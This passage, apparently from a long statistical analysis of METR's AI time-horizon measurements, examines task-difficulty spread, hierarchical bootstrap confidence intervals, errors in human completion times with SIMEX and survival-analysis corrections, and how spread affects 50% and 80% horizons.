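The flat stretch greatly affects the spread in equivalent length. Suppose, as before, that each doubling of length adds 0.2 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and one unit outside that range. An eight-minute task that is one unit harder than average for its length is as hard as an average 46-minute task, which is nearly six times as long. A two-hour task that is one unit harder than average is only as hard as an average four-hour task. The same spread in difficulty therefore produces a much wider spread in equivalent length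 for the shorter task.

The individual tasks on the chart could also give the wrong impression, because Model 2 pulls a task towards the difficulty expected for its length and family when the AI results contain little information. Suppose true difficulties have a standard deviation of two units around the average. If the error from using AI results alone is also two units, the plotted points will have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the error is six units, the points' standard deviation will be about 0.6. Few AIs are strong enough to provide much information about the hardest long tasks, so the points for those tasks could lie close to the curve even if their difficulties vary a lot.

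### Other differences between short and long tasks

METR's short and long tasks differ in more than length, so a change in spread along the scale could have several causes.

The shortest tasks, the SWAA questions, belong to only five families, so any estimate of how much families vary among tasks that take a few seconds depends on those five. Some are multiple-choice questions that an AI can guess correctly a quarter of the time, which limits how hard they can appear. METR also removed questions that more than one person failed. Among the long tasks, the RE-Bench problems have an assigned length instead of a measured one. Comparing tasks only within HCAST would avoid some of these differences.

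Even then, the mix of topics could change with length. METR notes that the kinds of tasks that happen to be common at a certain length strongly influence the results. For example, security contests dominated the two-to-four-hour band in TH1. If tasks of one length mostly share a topic, they may look similar in difficulty only because they require the same skills. Results from a family with just one task also can't separate differences between families from differences within them.

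METR prefers tasks that models may be able to do within a year or two, which could hide growth in the spread. This preference tends to exclude long tasks that are already easy for AIs and long tasks that will remain out of reach for many years, so the remaining long tasks would vary less than long tasks in general.

Errors in the human times could make the spread appear to grow with task length. If an expert's estimate for a task is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Estimates are noisier than timed attempts, and METR relies on estimates more for long tasks. If the true spread were two doublings of equivalent length at every task length, errors of the size found in METR's analysis would make it appear to be about 2.1 doublings for tasks that three people had completed and 2.5 for tasks with only an estimate.

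METR reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If this overhead takes five minutes, a task with one minute of real work takes six minutes and a task with five minutes of real work takes ten, so the second has five times as much work but is only 1.7 times as long. On tasks of several hours, the same five minutes hardly matter. The overhead could therefore widen the spread among short tasks, and it might also help to explain the flat stretch.

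No published reanalysis of METR's data settles whether the spread grows with length, and the data include too few long tasks to measure their spread precisely. Even if the true difficulties of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's TH1.1 were known exactly, independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.80 to 1.34 times the observed value. Tasks in the same family are not independent, and with only ten independent tasks the interval would run from 0.69 to 1.83 times.

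A better test would use the same kinds of work at several lengths, for example 15 minutes, 2 hours and 16 hours, with many task families at each length. Several people would complete each task, and the AIs tested would range from those that fail most of the long tasks to those that solve most of them.

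## What a bootstrapped confidence interval covers

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with every time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty that a different set of tasks would have given a different horizon, and METR uses the interval to show how different it might have been. Kwa explains in METR's January note that 2.5% of the time, METR would happen to draw tasks hard enough for its code to return a horizon below the lower limit.

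METR draws thousands of new suites from the one it has, because the ideal approach, building thousands of suites by the same process and testing the AI on each one, is impractical. This technique, called the bootstrap, works if the suite's tasks resemble a random sample from a wider population of tasks. The variation between the redrawn suites then approximates the variation between suites that METR might have built.

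### Drawing new suites from the old one

For one AI and the 79 task families of TH1.1, the procedure is:

1. Draw 79 families at random with replacement, so that a family can come up several times or not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family has, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw as many runs as the AI made on it, usually six or eight, with replacement.
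4. Recompute the task weights for the new sample.
5. Refit the success curve and record the horizon.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples.
7. Sort the recorded horizons and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Statisticians call this a hierarchical bootstrap because it redraws the data at several levels. Other fields use it too, and *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (Saravanan, Berman and Sober, 2020) covers its use on brain data. The method needs a lot of computing. Kwa says METR's whole analysis takes around 300,000 curve fits, mostly for confidence intervals, and gives this as one reason for keeping the curve simple.

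Step 4 matters because a task's weight depends on the size of its family, and redrawing changes how many tasks from each family are in the sample. An earlier version of METR's code left this step out, and adding it was one of the repairs in METR's small experiment with its own code. A maintainer made this repair in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that scored only 0.25 out of 1, and all three AIs scored zero.

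METR draws families before tasks because an AI's results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated. If it drew the 228 tasks directly, a family of 20 crosswords would supply between 12 and 28 tasks to nearly every new suite, and the interval would hardly reflect what happens in a suite without crosswords. When METR draws families, crosswords are missing from 37% of the new suites, come up once in another 37%, and at least twice in the remaining 26%. Drawing families is closer to how people build suites, since someone who never thinks of crosswords leaves out all 20 tasks.

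### Why more tasks help more than more runs

A small example shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose an AI attempts 14 tasks six times each. TH1 had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which *How to game the METR plot* calls far too few for the conclusions people draw from them. In the wider population of such tasks, the AI always solves a third, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time, a pattern much like GPT-5's near its horizon. The AI's true average success rate is therefore 50%.

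Let B be the variance of the success rates between tasks, which is 1/6, or about 0.167, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same task:

W = 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The tasks that the AI always or never solves add nothing to W, because all their runs end the same way. With m tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

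B / m + W / (m × r)

For 14 tasks and six runs, the variance of the measured average is 0.0119 + 0.0010 = 0.0129. Its square root, about 0.114 or 11.4 percentage points, is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

An analyst who treated the 84 runs as independent would divide the total variance of a run, 0.25, by 84 and get a standard error of 5.5 points, less than half the correct figure. That calculation would be right for 84 different tasks with one run each:

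| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 13.4 points |
| 14 | 6 | 11.4 points |
| 14 | unlimited | 10.9 points |
| 28 | 3 | 8.3 points |
| 84 | 1 | 5.5 points |

Even unlimited runs of METR's 14 tasks would leave an error of 10.9 points, because repeating the same tasks doesn't show whether they are easier or harder than usual. Spreading the 84 runs over 28 tasks reduces the error far more than adding runs. In this example, 84 runs on 14 tasks provide about as much information about the average as one run on each of 19 tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined the error from tasks and the error from runs separately in their forecast of when AIs will reach a one-month horizon, redrawing only the tasks in one analysis and only the runs in another.

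Families increase the error further. Suppose that the 14 tasks form seven families of two and that half of B comes from differences between families. The variance of the average is then

0.083 / 7 + 0.083 / 14 + 0.083 / 84 ≈ 0.0188

and the standard error rises to 13.7 points.

The effect on the horizon depends on the slope of the success curve. If the measured success rate at the true horizon is 61.4% instead of 50%, the odds are 1.59 instead of 1. By the odds formula, the measured horizon is then too long by a factor of 1.59^(1/β), which is about 1.6 when β is 1 and about 2.2 when β is 0.6. METR fits all of its tasks at once, so results at other lengths limit such errors, but the errors still help explain why its intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction.

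### What stays the same in every redrawn suite

The interval includes the effect of which tasks happened to be in the suite and of chance differences between runs. In a note from March 2026, METR calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results and considers it already included in the intervals. This is true of the luck of the draw, but anything that stays the same in all 10,000 redrawn suites can't widen the interval. That includes:

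- Errors in human times. A task whose length is twice what it should be keeps that length every time it comes up. Moss warns in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that his own interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, is too narrow because he also treated the human times as known.
- The form of the curve. METR fits the same kind of curve to every redrawn suite. Until March 2026, its code also contained a mistaken penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too flat. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The old intervals gave no sign of the mistake because every refit repeated it.
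- Work that the suite lacks. No task in METR's 2025 suite requires a mouse, and none involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Redrawing can leave out a family that the suite contains, but it can't add a kind of work that the suite doesn't have.
- The makers' choices. If METR's preference for tasks that models may manage within a year or two makes them unusually easy or hard for their length, the same is true of every redrawn suite.
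- The software around the AI. METR ran all the attempts behind a given estimate with a particular scaffold and evaluation platform, and another setup might have got better results from the same model.

Judging the difference between two estimates by whether one falls inside the other's confidence interval can be misleading, as METR's change of platform in January 2026 shows. METR moved from Vivaria, its own platform, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the same TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes with Inspect. The lower figure is well inside the Vivaria interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, but much of that interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same on both platforms.

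METR therefore compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, but its scores did not differ significantly. A change of a third in one model's horizon can be due to chance, even when a similar change in another's is at least partly real.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

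A direct test of an interval is to measure the same AI with another suite. METR did something close to this when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It lists estimates from both suites for seven models, with the horizons and 95% intervals in minutes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
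| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, and six of the seven do. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

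The overlap between the two suites makes this result weaker evidence for the intervals. Of the 170 tasks in TH1 and the 228 in TH1.1, 155 are in both. Easy or hard tasks among those 155 push both estimates in the same direction, so the two horizons should be closer together than horizons from unrelated suites.

For a simple average over equally weighted, independent tasks, one can calculate how much closer. If v is the variance of the success rate between tasks, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

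v × (1/170 + 1/228 − 2 × 155 / (170 × 228))

The last term accounts for the shared tasks, and without it the variance would be about four and a half times as large. With two unrelated suites of these sizes, the new estimate should fall inside the old 95% interval only about 86% of the time, because the new estimate has its own error. With 155 shared tasks, the figure is more than 99%, or about 97% if the 53 shared tasks that METR revised count as entirely new.

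Six out of seven is 86%, the rate one would expect if METR had replaced the whole suite. The seven models were tested on the same tasks, so their results aren't independent, and six hits and one miss are weak evidence about whether the intervals are wide enough.

The doubling time since 2023 has the same problem. The TH1.1 figure of 131 days is barely inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns that the interval describes the results expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the TH1 and TH1.1 task sets overlap substantially. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models.

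The added tasks most likely came from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, which is also the explanation METR prefers. They were HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original paper and that later passed its quality checks. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so it considers a small change in what the horizon measures natural. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow for a reader who wants to know what horizon another competent team would have measured, because a team with its own ideas about good tasks would not draw from METR's 79 families.

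### Leaving out the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI companies can't train on them, but 34 of the 228 are public: one of the 66 SWAA questions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. In its March note, METR recalculated every model's horizon without these 34.

For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. That is in line with chance, since leaving out 34 random tasks would typically change a horizon by about 15% if its confidence interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

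METR attributes almost all of this to the five eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Among the other public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, Opus 4.6 scored 83% on a puzzle about finding a hidden formula, up from 0% for Opus 4.5, while both models failed a document-search task every time.

METR thinks Opus 4.6's scores are genuine, rather than a result of having seen the public problems in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The goal in RE-Bench problems is to get the best possible result on some measure, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this kind of work.

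If that is right, neither horizon is correct. The longer one counts five eight-hour tasks of a type the model excels at, and the shorter one counts none. Which is more accurate depends on how common such work is among long tasks, a population METR has not defined precisely.

The bootstrap accounts for this only in part. METR's names for the tasks suggest that each RE-Bench problem is its own family. If so, each has the full weight of 1, and only about 0.6% of redrawn suites lack all five. But the problems share a source, a format and a length, and METR could easily have built a suite without RE-Bench. If the five were treated as one family, 37% of redrawn suites would lack them, and the interval for Opus 4.6 would probably be wider at the lower end. The bootstrap treats a strength or weakness that spans several families as several independent results, so its usefulness depends on how well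 the tasks are grouped.

### Few families at the long end

The bootstrap is more reliable when there are many families to draw from. For an average of normally distributed values, one per family, a standard calculation gives how often an interval meant to contain the true average 95% of the time actually does so:

| Families | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 79 | 94% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 85% |

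A bootstrapped interval based on few families is too narrow, because a small sample usually contains less variation than the population and redrawing from it can't restore the missing variation. With 79 families, almost no variation is lost. *Bootstrap confidence intervals when sample size is really small* (2020) criticises a guide for biologists for not stating the small-sample problem plainly.

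The number of task families that help determine the curve depends on the model. For a model with a horizon of 30 minutes, many families contain tasks close enough to that length to help. For the strongest models, the curve depends heavily on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which belong to at most 31 families and probably fewer. The total of 79 families is therefore a poor guide to how well the interval works for these models.

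The problem is worse when the results are all passes or all failures. Suppose a suite has only five long families, with one task each, and the AI solves all of them on every run. Every redrawn set of long tasks will also show 100% success, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty about long tasks. Yet an AI that can solve only 55% of such tasks has a 5% chance of solving all five. METR's interval for the horizon would still have some width, because the other families vary from one redrawn suite to the next, but it would leave out an important part of the uncertainty.

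Redrawing at every level partly makes up for having few families. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler version, the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups and keeps everything inside them. In the earlier example with seven families of two tasks, the true standard error was 13.7 points. Redrawing only the families would give about 12.7 points on average, which is too low because there are only seven. METR's procedure also redraws tasks and runs, which adds variation that the differences between families already include, and would give about 14.3. The underestimate from having few families and the overestimate from the extra redrawing nearly cancel here, but they may not in METR's data.

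Another difficulty is how METR turns the redrawn horizons into an interval. It uses percentiles, which clearly suit lopsided results better than adding and subtracting the same amount. On TH1, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from the estimate divided by 2.6 to the estimate multiplied by 4.4. When a redrawn suite contains few long tasks that the model fails, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length, sometimes beyond the longest task. The upper percentile reflects these cases.

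There is also an argument for turning the interval around. If redrawn suites sometimes give a horizon 4.4 times as long as the original suite's, then the original suite may itself have given a horizon 4.4 times too long. By this reasoning, the interval should extend 4.4 times below the estimate and 2.6 times above it. METR's intervals and the reversed ones compare as follows:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Percentile interval | Reversed interval |
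|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 66 to 759 minutes |
| TH1.1 | 170 to 729 minutes | 140 to 602 minutes |

On TH1.1, which has more than twice as many long tasks, the two intervals are much closer to each other. With few long tasks, the limits depend heavily on which version is used, a choice most readers never notice, and the upper limit is less certain than the lower. A simulation could show which version works better. It would generate results from a success curve with a known horizon, using the families and task lengths of TH1.1, and count how often each interval contains that horizon.

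The main alternative is to model the differences between families, tasks and runs. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap with Bayesian models of this type, on question-answering benchmarks and a benchmark for AI agents. It reports that the methods that ignore how the data are grouped give biased performance estimates. It also tests how reliable the methods are when data are scarce.

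Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 has a similar structure. It uses a smooth curve through all lengths to estimate how much families differ at each length, so perfect scores on five long families would not reduce the estimated spread among long families to zero. This requires the additional assumption that the spread among shorter tasks is some guide to the spread among long ones.

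## Errors in the human completion times

METR's bootstrap keeps each task's human completion time fixed when it redraws the suite, although some of these times come from only one or two people and others from an expert's guess. If METR lists a two-hour task at eight hours, a model that solves it gets credit for an eight-hour task. In his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry called errors in the human times the part of the analysis he felt least certain about.

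### How accurate the times are

Kwa and colleagues collected 558 timed attempts at TH1's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Of these, 51% succeeded, compared with 95% for the SWAA questions. Tasks average about three successes each, but they often have between zero and two, according to a METR researcher's comment on Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

TH1 had 21 tasks with only an estimated length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in TH1.1 have only an estimated length, which is about 66 tasks. If the SWAA questions are left out, these are about four in ten of the TH1.1 tasks.

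Barry measured the errors in both kinds of length. For timed attempts, he assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated how much this factor varies from tasks that several people had finished. For expert estimates, he used tasks that METR had first estimated and later timed. The logarithms of the errors had a standard deviation of 0.78 for single attempts and 1.05 for estimates. In a normal distribution, 80% of values are within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so 80% of single attempts are within a factor of

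exp(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7

of the true length. The same calculation gives a factor of 3.8 for estimates. Barry rounds these to about 3 and 4.

Combining n successful attempts divides the standard deviation by √n:

| Source of the task length | Standard deviation of the log error | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
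| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 |

These figures may be too optimistic. Barry's model treats the errors as independent, but Witkin notes that METR's 140 testers attempted about four tasks each, so one slow person can raise the recorded times for several tasks. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, while METR relies on estimates for tasks that nobody finished, which may be harder for an expert to judge.

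### Geometric and ordinary averages

Barry's measurements also help to explain why ordinary averages would be about 25% longer than the geometric means that METR uses. If the logarithms of people's times have a standard deviation of 0.78, the ordinary average of many attempts is longer than the geometric mean by a factor of

exp(0.78² / 2) ≈ 1.36

The expected difference between the two averages is about 26% with four attempts and about 16% with two. With one attempt, the averages are the same.

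The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical tester needs, while the ordinary average is more useful to an employer who pays for the total hours. Switching to ordinary averages would raise the measured times of many shorter tasks but few of the longest, because the longest tasks' times are mostly expert estimates, which would not change. The horizons of older models would therefore rise more than those of the newest. Even if the oldest models' horizons rose by 25% and the newest models' not at all, total growth over the whole trend would fall by only about a third of a doubling.

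### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimates

Estimates that are right on average can still make the longest tasks in a suite look too long. Suppose an expert estimates the lengths of 100 tasks, of which 80 really take four hours and 20 really take 16. If one estimate in ten is at least four times too high, about eight of the four-hour tasks will be estimated at 16 hours or more. About half of the 16-hour tasks will be too, which adds ten. So about eight of the 18 tasks with estimates that long really take four hours.

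The size of the effect depends on how noisy the times are and how rare long tasks are. If the logarithms of the true lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation S around a median m, and the errors have standard deviation s, the best guess for a task with listed length L is

log(true length) = log m + S² / (S² + s²) × (log L − log m)

With a median of one hour and S = 1.5, for example, a task that an expert estimated at 16 hours probably takes about 6.4 hours. If the 16 hours came from one timed attempt, the best guess is 8.9 hours, and with four attempts it is 13.4 hours. The correction is largest for estimates, which METR uses for most of its longest tasks.

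This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 12 hours and a slope β of 1. It solves 75% of tasks that really take four hours and 43% of those that take 16 hours. Its average success rate on the 18 tasks in the example is therefore about 57%. If METR lists them all at 16 hours, the model's horizon appears to be longer than 16 hours.

For a model whose horizon is near the middle of the suite's task lengths, errors in both directions roughly cancel at the 50% horizon but not at the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a true horizon of four hours and the same slope. If half of the tasks listed at four hours really take one hour and the other half take 16, the model solves 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, which still averages 50%. But if half of the tasks listed at one hour really take 15 minutes and the other half take four hours, it solves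 94% and 50%, which averages 72% instead of the correct 80%. The model therefore appears to reach 80% only on tasks shorter than an hour. Long tasks listed as short lower this average more than short tasks listed as long raise it, because success on easy tasks is already close to 100%.

### Capping lengths at eight hours

Barry tried a simple correction that capped every task length at eight hours. He chose this limit because he thought there was good reason to believe that several tasks really take at least that long. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The horizons of older models and the 80% horizons changed less.

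Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, longer than any task in the capped data. Barry takes this as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths aren't the main cause of the long horizons. Shortening tasks lowers horizons even if the original lengths were right, so the modest fall is more reassuring.

The cap is too crude to show the full effect of the errors. It lowers the listed times of tasks that really take 20 hours, and it doesn't correct a two-hour task listed at six hours.

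### Adding noise to estimate the effect of noise

Barry's other correction uses a statistical technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He can't remove unknown errors from the human times, but he can add more errors, see how the horizons change, and extend the pattern backwards:

1. Multiply each HCAST or RE-Bench task length by a random factor. The logarithm of the factor has variance λ × 0.78² / n for a task with n successful attempts and λ × 1.05² for a task with an estimate. At λ = 1, this doubles the noise variance that Barry thinks the data already contain. The SWAA times stay the same.
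2. Create 200 altered datasets for each value of λ and refit the success curve to each.
3. Fit the relation between added noise and horizon as: new horizon / original horizon = exp(b × λ).
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original horizon × exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon falls by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average. But the effect varied between individual datasets, with a 95% range from no change to a 150% increase.

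The correction also depends on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate, because no data exist for negative noise. An exponential that rises by 57% as λ goes from 0 to 1 falls by 36% as λ goes to −1, while a straight line with the same rise falls by 57%. Barry suggests a reduction of roughly 30% for the strongest models but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

He repeated the calculation with a slope shared by all models, and with METR's private tasks only. The uncorrected horizons for the shared slope in this table follow from his percentages:

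| Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Uncorrected | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slope, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Shared slope, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | −6% |
| Own slope, private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Shared slope, private tasks | about 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min | −3% |

On all tasks, the two kinds of curve disagree by more than three hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it. This is probably because noise among the longest tasks can flatten Opus 4.6's own curve but has much less influence on a slope fitted to all models. The agreement after the correction is some evidence that the standard curve overstates this model's horizon, but it doesn't confirm the size of the noise, since Barry used the same noise figures for both curves.

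The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 rises by 9% with its own slope on all tasks and by 19% on private tasks. For recent models in general, Barry suggests an increase of about 20%, with a range of 0 to 50%.

For models before Claude Opus 4.5, SIMEX barely changes the 50% horizons. This agrees with an earlier sensitivity analysis, mentioned in Kwa's January note, in which adding independent noise to the human times had little effect. Random errors became important only when models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

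### What failed attempts reveal

Barry's corrections assume that the errors in the logarithms are centred on zero. This assumption may be wrong, because METR discards failed attempts. Suppose five people would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to finish a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after ten hours gives up. Three succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is four hours. The geometric mean for all five people would be eight hours, so the listed length is half what it should be.

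The two failures still contain information, because each of those people would have needed more than ten hours. Statisticians call such times censored. Survival analysis, a set of methods for data of this kind, chooses the distribution of completion times that maximises

Σ log f(t) + Σ log(1 − F(c))

The first sum runs over the successes, and f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t. The second sum runs over the failures, and 1 − F(c) is the probability of needing longer than c, the time at which the person stopped. A failure after ten hours changes the result much more than a failure after a few minutes, because nearly everyone needs longer than a few minutes for a long task.

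METR left failures out because, as Kwa explains, testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. This is a serious objection to survival analysis, which assumes that a person who stops after three hours had the same prospects as others still working at that point. The method overestimates a task's length if someone who was almost finished submits a wrong answer after misreading the instructions, and underestimates it if someone gives up after an hour because the task looks like a week's work. Kwa accepts that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths.

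ErnestScribbler estimated the size of this effect in a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. Taking failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in this and every other variation.

The doubling time can remain stable even when the horizon estimates change. If the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the measured growth between them would increase by a factor of only 1.47 / 1.28, or 1.15. That is a fifth of a doubling, which makes little difference over a trend with many doublings.

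### Random errors and errors shared by all testers

ErnestScribbler's main aim was to stop treating the human times as known. The reanalysis accounts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the rough estimates for tasks that nobody finished, and includes the resulting uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and doubling times. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which ErnestScribbler has published so that others can check it.

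Including the uncertainty in human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4.5's interval on TH1.1 would widen from 170–729 minutes to roughly 150–810 minutes. The increase is modest because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel, and because the choice of tasks already makes the intervals wide. Widening an interval doesn't correct a bias, so this result is compatible with Barry's finding that noise lengthens the newest models' horizons.

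An error shared by all testers has a much larger effect. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.83, close to the 0.78 that Barry measured for single attempts. A two-hour horizon could then be from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes, depending on how the testers compare with the workers they represent. Adding testers from the same pool wouldn't reduce this error, but it wouldn't affect the trend if it were the same at every task length.

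The error in the completion times may vary with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers worked on harder tasks, and considers this the one bias that could change the doubling time. If typical professionals timed the ten-minute tasks but people who work twice as fast timed the eight-hour tasks, a typical professional would need 16 hours for a task listed at eight. The newest models' measured horizons would then be half their true length, the older models' would be about right, and true progress would be faster than METR's chart shows.

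This could happen even if METR assigned testers at random. If only the most skilled people can finish a hard task, discarding failed attempts leaves only the skilled people's times. Survival analysis can correct for some of this, but only if the weaker testers would eventually have finished. Someone who lacks the necessary knowledge might never finish.

### Corrections in opposite directions

Most of these changes affect recent models' 50% horizons by amounts of similar size, but not in the same direction:

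| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correct random noise with SIMEX | about 25–40% shorter for Opus 4.6 with its own slope |
| Count failed attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Use ordinary averages | up to about 25% longer, less where tasks have estimates |

If the increase for failed attempts also applied to Opus 4.6 after the SIMEX correction, its horizon would be between about 9 hours 45 minutes and 11 hours 15 minutes, only 6 to 19% below the published 12 hours. Multiplying the two corrections is crude, because counting failures would also change the task lengths and noise levels that SIMEX starts from.

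The two corrections address different errors, both of which could be present. SIMEX corrects for random errors, which matter most where METR relies on estimates. Counting failures corrects for measured times that are too short because slow people drop out. An expert's estimate isn't an average of successful times, so leaving out failures doesn't shorten it in the same way. For the newest models, whose horizons depend most on estimated tasks, SIMEX's downward correction may therefore matter more. But this assumes that experts don't underestimate long tasks, which nobody has been able to check on tasks that people rarely finish.

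More timed attempts on those tasks would help most. With Barry's figure of 0.78, one successful attempt at each of the 26 tasks of eight hours or more that lack measured times would determine their average error to within a factor of

exp(1.96 × 0.78 / √26) ≈ 1.35

at 95% confidence, provided that the successes aren't a biased sample. If the listed lengths are right, this would take at least 208 hours of successful work, and more than 400 hours if half of the attempts fail. METR would need to record when and why people fail, so that an analyst can separate those who ran out of time from those who misread the instructions.

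Testing whether stronger people worked on harder tasks requires data on individual testers. When Moss reanalysed METR's public data, they contained only the geometric mean for each task. With individual times and an anonymous label for each person, an analyst could fit

log(time) = log(task length) − speed + random error

and check whether the people who timed long tasks were faster on other tasks too. Four attempts per person are too few to measure anyone's speed accurately, but they could reveal a difference between groups if enough people had worked on both short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

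## How spread and curve shape change the 50% and 80% horizons

Even if every human completion time were exact, tasks of the same length would still differ in how hard they are for AIs. This spread flattens the success curve. It has little effect on the 50% horizon but can easily cut the 80% horizon in half. Several curves also fit METR's results about equally well but give different horizons.

### How spread flattens a success curve

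Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 1.5 each time a task's difficulty doubles. Difficulty means the length of an average task that is equally hard. Among tasks of the same length, difficulty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two doublings. A task one standard deviation harder than average is therefore as hard as an average task four times as long.

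The AI solves an average one-hour task 95% of the time. If a one-hour task is one standard deviation easier than average, the success rate rises to 99.8%. If it is one standard deviation harder, the rate falls to 50%. Hard tasks lower the average far more than easy tasks raise it, because success can't go above 100%. On tasks longer than the horizon, the effect is reversed:

| Task length | Task of average difficulty | Randomly drawn task |
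|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 19% |
| 64 hours | 0.2% | 4% |

A common approximation gives the slope for randomly drawn tasks. If a is the slope for a single task and s is the standard deviation of difficulty in doublings, then

average slope ≈ a / √(1 + (π/8) × a² × s²)

With a = 1.5 and s = 2, this is 1.5 / 2.13, or about 0.70.

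At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope shows how many doublings the 80% horizon is below the 50% horizon:

| | Slope per doubling | Doublings below 4 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of average difficulty | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2 h 06 min |
| Randomly drawn task | 0.70 | 1.97 | 1 h 01 min |

Calculating the average numerically, as Nguyen and Fithian do in Model 2, gives 1 hour 2 minutes, so the approximation works well here. The horizon for a randomly drawn task is usually the more useful, because someone who gives an AI a new task rarely knows whether it is unusually hard for its length.

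### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

In February 2026, Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, so he thought its horizons applied only to tasks of average difficulty.

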